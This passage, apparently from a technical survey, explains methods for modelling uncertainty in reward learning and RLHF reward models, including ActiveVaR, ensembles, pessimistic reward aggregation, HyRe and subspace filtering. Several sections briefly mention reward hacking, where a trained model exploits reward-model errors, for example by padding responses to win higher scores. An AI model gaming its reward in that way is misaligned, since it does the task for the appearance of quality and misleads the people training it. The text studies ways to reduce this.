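### Asking where a mistake would be expensive

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward equally, even uncertainty that doesn't affect what the agent should do. Suppose the lawn robot has narrowed the penalty to either 4 or 8. Crossing the lawn saves 3, so going around is best either way. A question that distinguishes the two penalties could still gain a full bit of information, but the robot would take the same route whatever the answer.

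Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by policy loss instead. Their method, ActiveVaR, applies the loss bound from the previous section to each state separately:

1. Draw reward samples given the demonstrations so far, and find the best policy π for the most probable one.
2. For every state s and sample i, compute the loss V*(s; θ_i) − V_π(s; θ_i).
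3. In each state, take a high-confidence bound on the 95 per cent quantile of these losses.
4. Ask the person what to do in the state with the highest bound, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
5. Stop when the highest bound falls below a chosen limit.

The sampling already provides the optimal values in step 2. In the lawn example, every loss is zero, so the robot doesn't ask the human.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference on a grid with coloured cells. For the second question, a method that chooses the state where the samples disagree most about the best action picks one next to a blue cell. But the agent can't avoid blue from that side of the grid, so knowing the reward for blue would not help. ActiveVaR chooses a state next to a yellow cell instead. On random grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy loss faster than the disagreement method.

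In another test, the robot showed a short trajectory and the person marked its good and bad parts. ARC, an earlier method that maximises information gain, learned more from each question than ActiveVaR did, but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. In these grids, ActiveVaR was only slightly better than choosing the starting state at random, probably because almost every state was informative. In a grid with few informative states, choosing at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

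The method also worked in a simulated table-setting task, where the robot had to learn to put a vase in the centre of the table or a spoon in a bowl. It generated 50 arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the largest possible placement error. This led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements.

A high loss means that a mistake in that state would be serious, but the person's answer may not prevent it. ActiveVaR doesn't predict answers, so it may keep choosing a state where the answers are too noisy to help. Because it uses a quantile of the loss, a reward function that holds only 2 per cent of the belief has little effect on its choice, even if the loss under that function would be disastrous.

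Brown and colleagues suggest dividing each loss by the optimal value to make the stopping limit easier to set. A limit of 5 per cent then means a return within 5 per cent of the best possible. This requires positive optimal values and a meaningful zero point. If a task only has penalties, its optimal values are negative, and dividing by them would make every loss look like a gain.

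## Does the approach carry over to neural reward models and language models?

Developers of large language models usually train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict how people will judge a response. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers fit it to pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, then train the language model to write responses with a high predicted reward. They call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual likelihood is again Bradley-Terry, so Bayes' rule defines a posterior over reward models just as it did over short parameter vectors. But the methods described so far can't sample from that posterior.

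If a reward model has two billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one reward sample takes up 4 gigabytes and a thousand samples take up 4 terabytes. With 60,000 comparisons in the data, evaluating the likelihood once takes 120,000 passes through the network. At 1,000 passes per second, each evaluation takes two minutes, and a chain of 100,000 steps would take about 139 days. The samples would also be nearly identical, because the number of steps a random walk needs for one independent draw grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A Gaussian approximation is no easier, since its covariance matrix would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. Bayesian REX avoided these problems by sampling only the weights of the last layer.

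### Are ensemble members posterior samples?

The common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. If each of the K members gets a weight of 1/K, the agent can compute means, spreads and the value of questions as before. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble and asked people about the pairs on which its members disagreed most. To save computing, many later ensembles share one large network and train only a small output network, or head, for each member.

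The five ensemble members aren't exact posterior samples, because training optimises for fit and doesn't draw reward functions in proportion to their probability. How often a training run ends near a given explanation depends on the optimiser and the starting point. Even five exact samples would represent the belief only coarsely. About a third of the time, they would miss an explanation that has 20 per cent of the probability.

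Penalising each member for moving away from its own random starting point can bring the ensemble closer to a posterior. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this produces exact posterior samples if the starting points come from the prior and each member trains on labels with fresh noise added. Without that noise, the members vary too little. For example, if the prior and a single measurement are equally precise, the members have half the variance of the posterior.

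Shared pretraining causes a more serious problem. Members that start from the same pretrained network inherit the same features, so if those features make long answers look thorough, every member may overrate long answers. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 3 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 1. The members then differ by only about 1, although each is typically wrong by 3.2. Averaging five of them reduces the typical error only to 3.0, while the error estimated from their spread is 0.45. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of reward-model errors, but that members can share failures.

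Members that agree can also appear to disagree, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on differences in reward and each member can add its own constant to every score. If one member scores two responses 0 and −1 and another scores them 10 and 9, they agree completely about the comparison, but the standard deviation of each response's scores is about 7. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a training penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

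### What matters for the quality of the uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to attach a standard deviation u to a predicted reward r:

- **Head ensemble:** several small networks on top of one frozen language model.
- **Adapter ensemble:** several sets of small additional weights, each of which changes all the layers of the language model.
- **Dropout:** one fine-tuned language model that predicts several times, each time with different random parts of its final representation switched off. The reward comes from how much fine-tuning has changed the probability of a response.
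- **Bayesian last layer:** a Gaussian posterior over the weights of a linear head, centred on the best fit.

Each method gives every response an interval, r plus or minus a multiple of u. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. To rank the methods, the paper rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones:

score = C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

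T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and C_T and C_F are how many of each are confident. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident in 4 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37.

The paper also measures calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For the upper and lower bounds, it counts an error only when the actual frequency falls outside them. Very wide bounds would therefore look perfectly calibrated, so the ranking score is also needed.

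The experiments used three preference datasets, ranging in size from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested the results on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some were general-purpose, while others had already been trained on 26 million comparisons to predict rewards.

The language model's size and earlier training made the most difference. The head ensemble and the Bayesian last layer, which both depend on frozen features, did much better when those features came from a model already trained on rewards. With features from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the other two methods. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the head ensemble on one dataset. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

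All four methods were similarly well calibrated, partly because the experimenters discarded settings with a high calibration error before choosing the best of the rest by the ranking score. They trained no language models against these rewards, so it is unclear whether the uncertainty estimates would remain accurate for the unusual responses that a language model produces when it optimises a reward.

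### Turning several rewards into one

To train a language model on an ensemble, developers usually need a single reward for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives formulas for this from the standard RLHF objective:

average reward − η KL(π, π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy π for departing from the original language model π_ref, and η sets the size of the penalty. (The paper calls it β, which here already stands for human rationality.) If the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x is certain, the best policy is

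π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/η)

Now suppose that the response has reward r_i under ensemble member i, which has weight w_i. The paper's optimistic derivation treats exp(r/η) as the probability that the response is optimal, after shifting rewards so that none is above zero. Averaging this probability over the members gives Σ w_i exp(r_i/η). For the best policy to keep the form above, exp(r̃/η) must equal this average, so the effective reward is

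r̃ = η log Σ w_i exp(r_i/η)

This is never below the mean, and it increases when the members disagree.

The pessimistic derivation imagines an opponent who replaces the weights w_i with new weights v_i to make the response look bad. The opponent pays a penalty for changing them, and minimises

Σ v_i r_i + η KL(v, w)

The solution is v_i = w_i exp(−r_i/η) / C, where C = Σ w_i exp(−r_i/η). Taking the logarithm gives log(v_i/w_i) = −r_i/η − log C, so the penalty equals −Σ v_i r_i − η log C. The reward terms cancel, which leaves

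r̃ = −η log Σ w_i exp(−r_i/η)

This is the entropic risk measure, with κ = 1/η, that Javed and colleagues tried in place of CVaR. They applied it to the return of a whole policy, whereas here the opponent can choose different weights for each response.

Several rules that developers already use are special cases of this formula. As η grows, the opponent can change the weights less and less, and the formula approaches the mean. As η falls to zero, it approaches the lowest reward any member assigns. If the rewards follow a Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the usual variance penalty, with coefficient 1/(2η).

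The paper's illustration has ten members, of which eight score a suspect response highly and two flag it as bad. With scores of 3 and −2, the mean is 2, the variance is 4, and the rules give:

| Rule | η = 10 | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | Effect of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.18 | 2.78 | 2.98 | Raises the reward |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | None |
| Pessimistic | 1.78 | −0.42 | −1.84 | Lowers it |
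| Mean minus variance/(2η) | 1.80 | 0.00 | −18.00 | Lowers it |
| Lowest member | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | Lowers it |

If every member gives another response a score of 1, the optimistic rule and the mean both rank the suspect response higher. The pessimistic rule does so at η = 10 but not at η = 1. At η = 0.1 the variance penalty lowers the suspect response's score to −18, far below the lowest score that any member gave.

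The paper calls the optimistic formula Bayes-optimal, but this depends on treating exp(r/η) as a probability. If the aim is to maximise average reward minus the KL penalty, the mean is correct, because the penalty doesn't depend on which reward function is right. The paper's coefficient for the variance penalty depends on using the same η for the policy's penalty and the opponent's. The paper does this for simplicity and acknowledges that the two could differ.

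The pessimistic estimates are all imprecise when the ensemble has few members. If rewards are Gaussian, the variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71 per cent. The exact formula depends heavily on the lowest scores when η is small. The paper recommends the variance version for small ensembles, although the last example shows that it can behave badly when two groups of members disagree.

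The paper reports no experiments beyond its illustration, so it supports the formulas only mathematically. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. The paper offers an explanation for these results, which is that the lowest score discards all the other information in the ensemble. None of the rules can correct a mistake that every member shares. If all ten members had scored the suspect response 3, every entry in the table would be 3.

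### Reweighting fixed members from a few examples

These rules give every member equal weight. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the weighted sets of the earlier sections. Its method, HyRe, trains 100 heads on one shared network and then changes only the weight given to each head for a new user or task. To keep the heads different, it adds the output of a separate, fixed random network to each of them. Together, the heads add only 0.03 per cent to the parameters of a two-billion-parameter model.

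To adapt, the agent takes a few comparisons from the new user and counts how many each head gets wrong:

w_k ∝ exp(−number of errors by head k)

Each error therefore divides a head's weight by 2.7. Lee and colleagues present this as a generalised form of Bayes' rule that replaces the likelihood with a loss. For comparisons, it is also an ordinary Bayesian update if we assume that the user agrees with the right head 73 per cent of the time, however much the two options differ in reward.

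Suppose that after five comparisons, 20 of 100 heads have made no errors, 50 have made one and 30 have made two. The three groups then have 47, 43 and 10 per cent of the weight, and the effective sample size is still 66. Degeneracy is therefore less of a danger here than in a long series of updates.

On RewardBench, the percentage of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly was:

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Best possible weights |
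|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

Example counts are per type of test data. The gains over the original model are modest, and the smaller model got worse with one example. Part of the advantage comes from extra information, because the original model had no labelled examples from the test data. The last column, where the weights are chosen using the test answers, shows that the heads differ in useful ways that ten examples are not enough to find.

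The update works better with error counts than with a standard log-likelihood loss. On one set of questions that a model should decline to answer, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6 to 71.3 per cent with error counts, but only to 62.3 per cent with the log-likelihood loss. Lee and colleagues explain that the log-likelihood loss has no upper limit, so a single mislabelled example can remove nearly all of a head's weight. The lawn robot that assumed β = 5 lost the true penalty in the same way. But with one example, the log-likelihood loss did better on two of the three datasets tested.

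In another test, people had compared answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The percentages of pairs ranked correctly were:

| Reward model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| HyRe with helpful examples | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| HyRe with harmless examples | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on helpful data | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 32.1 | 73.3 |

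Fine-tuning fits one goal much better but the other much worse. HyRe's gains and losses are both smaller. It did no better than equal weights in four tests where the type of input changed rather than people's preferences, probably because no head had learned the required behaviour. Most of the benefit of a larger ensemble came between 5 and 25 heads, with little gain beyond 50.

To check whether better weights lead to better text, the authors used the reweighted model to choose among existing summaries that people had rated. After 16 examples, its choices won 63.5 per cent of comparisons, while choices made with equal weights won 61.4 per cent. They did not train a language model on the reweighted reward.

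### Storing a distribution instead of samples

An agent can also store a distribution and draw reward functions from it whenever it needs them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* does this with PreferenceEKF, the Kalman-filter method from the first section. To make the covariance matrix manageable, it restricts the network's parameters θ to a small subspace:

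θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is the parameter vector found by ordinary training on a small initial dataset, z is a vector of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix A maps z to a change in all the network's parameters. The columns of A come from the main directions in which the parameters moved during that training, although random directions also work if there are enough of them. The agent stores a Gaussian over z, so the covariance matrix has 40,000 entries however large the network is.

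After each answer, the agent updates the Gaussian using only that answer. It then draws 100 values of z, converts them into reward networks and uses these to find the question with the highest information gain. Since the draws are new each time, their weights can't degenerate. But the agent will never draw a reward function outside the subspace.

The main experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per run and networks with two layers of 64 units. PreferenceEKF predicted the simulated person's answers at least as well as four other methods. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as MCMC on the last layer, mainly because the other methods retrained on all past answers. In a calibration test on one task, it had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest squared error.

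Although some methods learned better reward models, policies trained on the rewards from all the methods performed about equally well, and matched or fell slightly short of a policy trained on the true reward. None of the methods predicted the answers well when they came from a crowd of real people. The paper suggests that particle filters could replace the single-peaked Gaussian, though updates would be slower. It leaves open whether the subspace method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

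Another approach is to train one network to predict how uncertain each reward is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to output several quantiles of a response's rating. They adjust the resulting interval on held-out data so that it contains the actual rating about 90 per cent of the time. During RLHF, they convert the interval's width into a noise variance, which they use to reduce the influence of uncertain responses.

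Their adjustment applies to a method that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. The ordinary advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With s² for the variance left after subtracting the average noise, the new advantage is

s² / (s² + noise variance) × (r_i − mean) / s

In one example, a group of four responses has a mean reward of 9. A padded response gets 20 and a good one gets 8, and their ordinary advantages are +1.66 and −0.15. If the padded response has a noise variance of 100 and the others each have 1, its advantage falls to about +0.40, but the good response's advantage also falls, to −0.22. The method reduces the unreliable score's effect on its own response, but that score still raises the mean used to judge the others.

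The experiments tested only how well the model predicted ratings for the half of the responses it was most certain about. It did better than all the alternatives on three datasets. On one, it explained 79.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 77.0 per cent for the next best. Although the abstract claims a reduction in reward hacking, the reported experiments include no RLHF run.

A predicted variance also measures a different kind of uncertainty from a posterior. If raters disagree about a response, its interval should stay wide even with unlimited data. For a new kind of response, the interval may be narrow and wrong, because the coverage guarantee assumes responses like those in the held-out data. Like UA-PbRL's separate draws at each step, a separate variance for each response also leaves out shared errors.

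When people's preferences differ, a model can include a hidden variable z for each user, a short vector that describes them. The reward becomes r(x, y, z). A second network takes some of the user's earlier comparisons as input and outputs a distribution over z. Poddar and colleagues (2024) train both networks together. The agent can then draw several values of z for a new user, and each one gives a complete reward function.

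The belief about a user now covers perhaps a few dozen numbers, which is few enough for the earlier methods, so the agent could reweight samples of z after each answer or run MCMC over z. But the samples represent uncertainty only about the user, with the shared network assumed correct. Training also requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, which HyRe doesn't need because it trains its heads on everyone's comparisons together.

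### Particles written in plain language

A sample can be written in words instead of numbers. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, keep ten hypotheses written in English, such as a rule for classifying sequences of digits. A language model applies each hypothesis to the data to make predictions, and the share of correct predictions determines the hypothesis's weight. The same model uses the errors of the old hypotheses to propose new ones. A person can read the set and see which explanations the agent still treats as plausible.

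The weighted version reweights the hypotheses on the latest 40 data points. If the effective sample size falls below five, it uses systematic resampling and asks the language model to rewrite the copies, making small changes to hypotheses that perform well and larger ones to those that don't. In classification, each error divides a hypothesis's likelihood by 19, although tempering reduces this penalty at first.

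Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not exact Bayesian inference. They have no way to compute the probability that the language model would write a given hypothesis, so they leave the prior out of the weights. The weights also don't account for earlier resampling. Suppose two hypotheses have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and resampling produces eight copies of the first and two of the second. If the agent weights the unchanged copies by the same data again, the first hypothesis gets 94 per cent of the total weight without any new evidence.

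The method nevertheless predicted well on seven small artificial tasks. In one, where the label depended on whether the sum of four digits was even, the weighted set was right on every test item in all three runs. An equal vote among five independent searches, each returning one hypothesis, was right only 67.2 per cent of the time because wrong hypotheses outvoted correct ones. In a related version without weights, accepting every proposed rewrite instead of rejecting poor ones lowered accuracy from 97.2 to 75.0 per cent. The weighted method took about 16 times as long as a single search.

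Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven general prediction problems, but not on reward learning. To apply it to reward learning, an agent could store sentences such as "the owner minds people crossing the lawn only when it is wet" and have a language model predict which of two plans an owner with that preference would choose.
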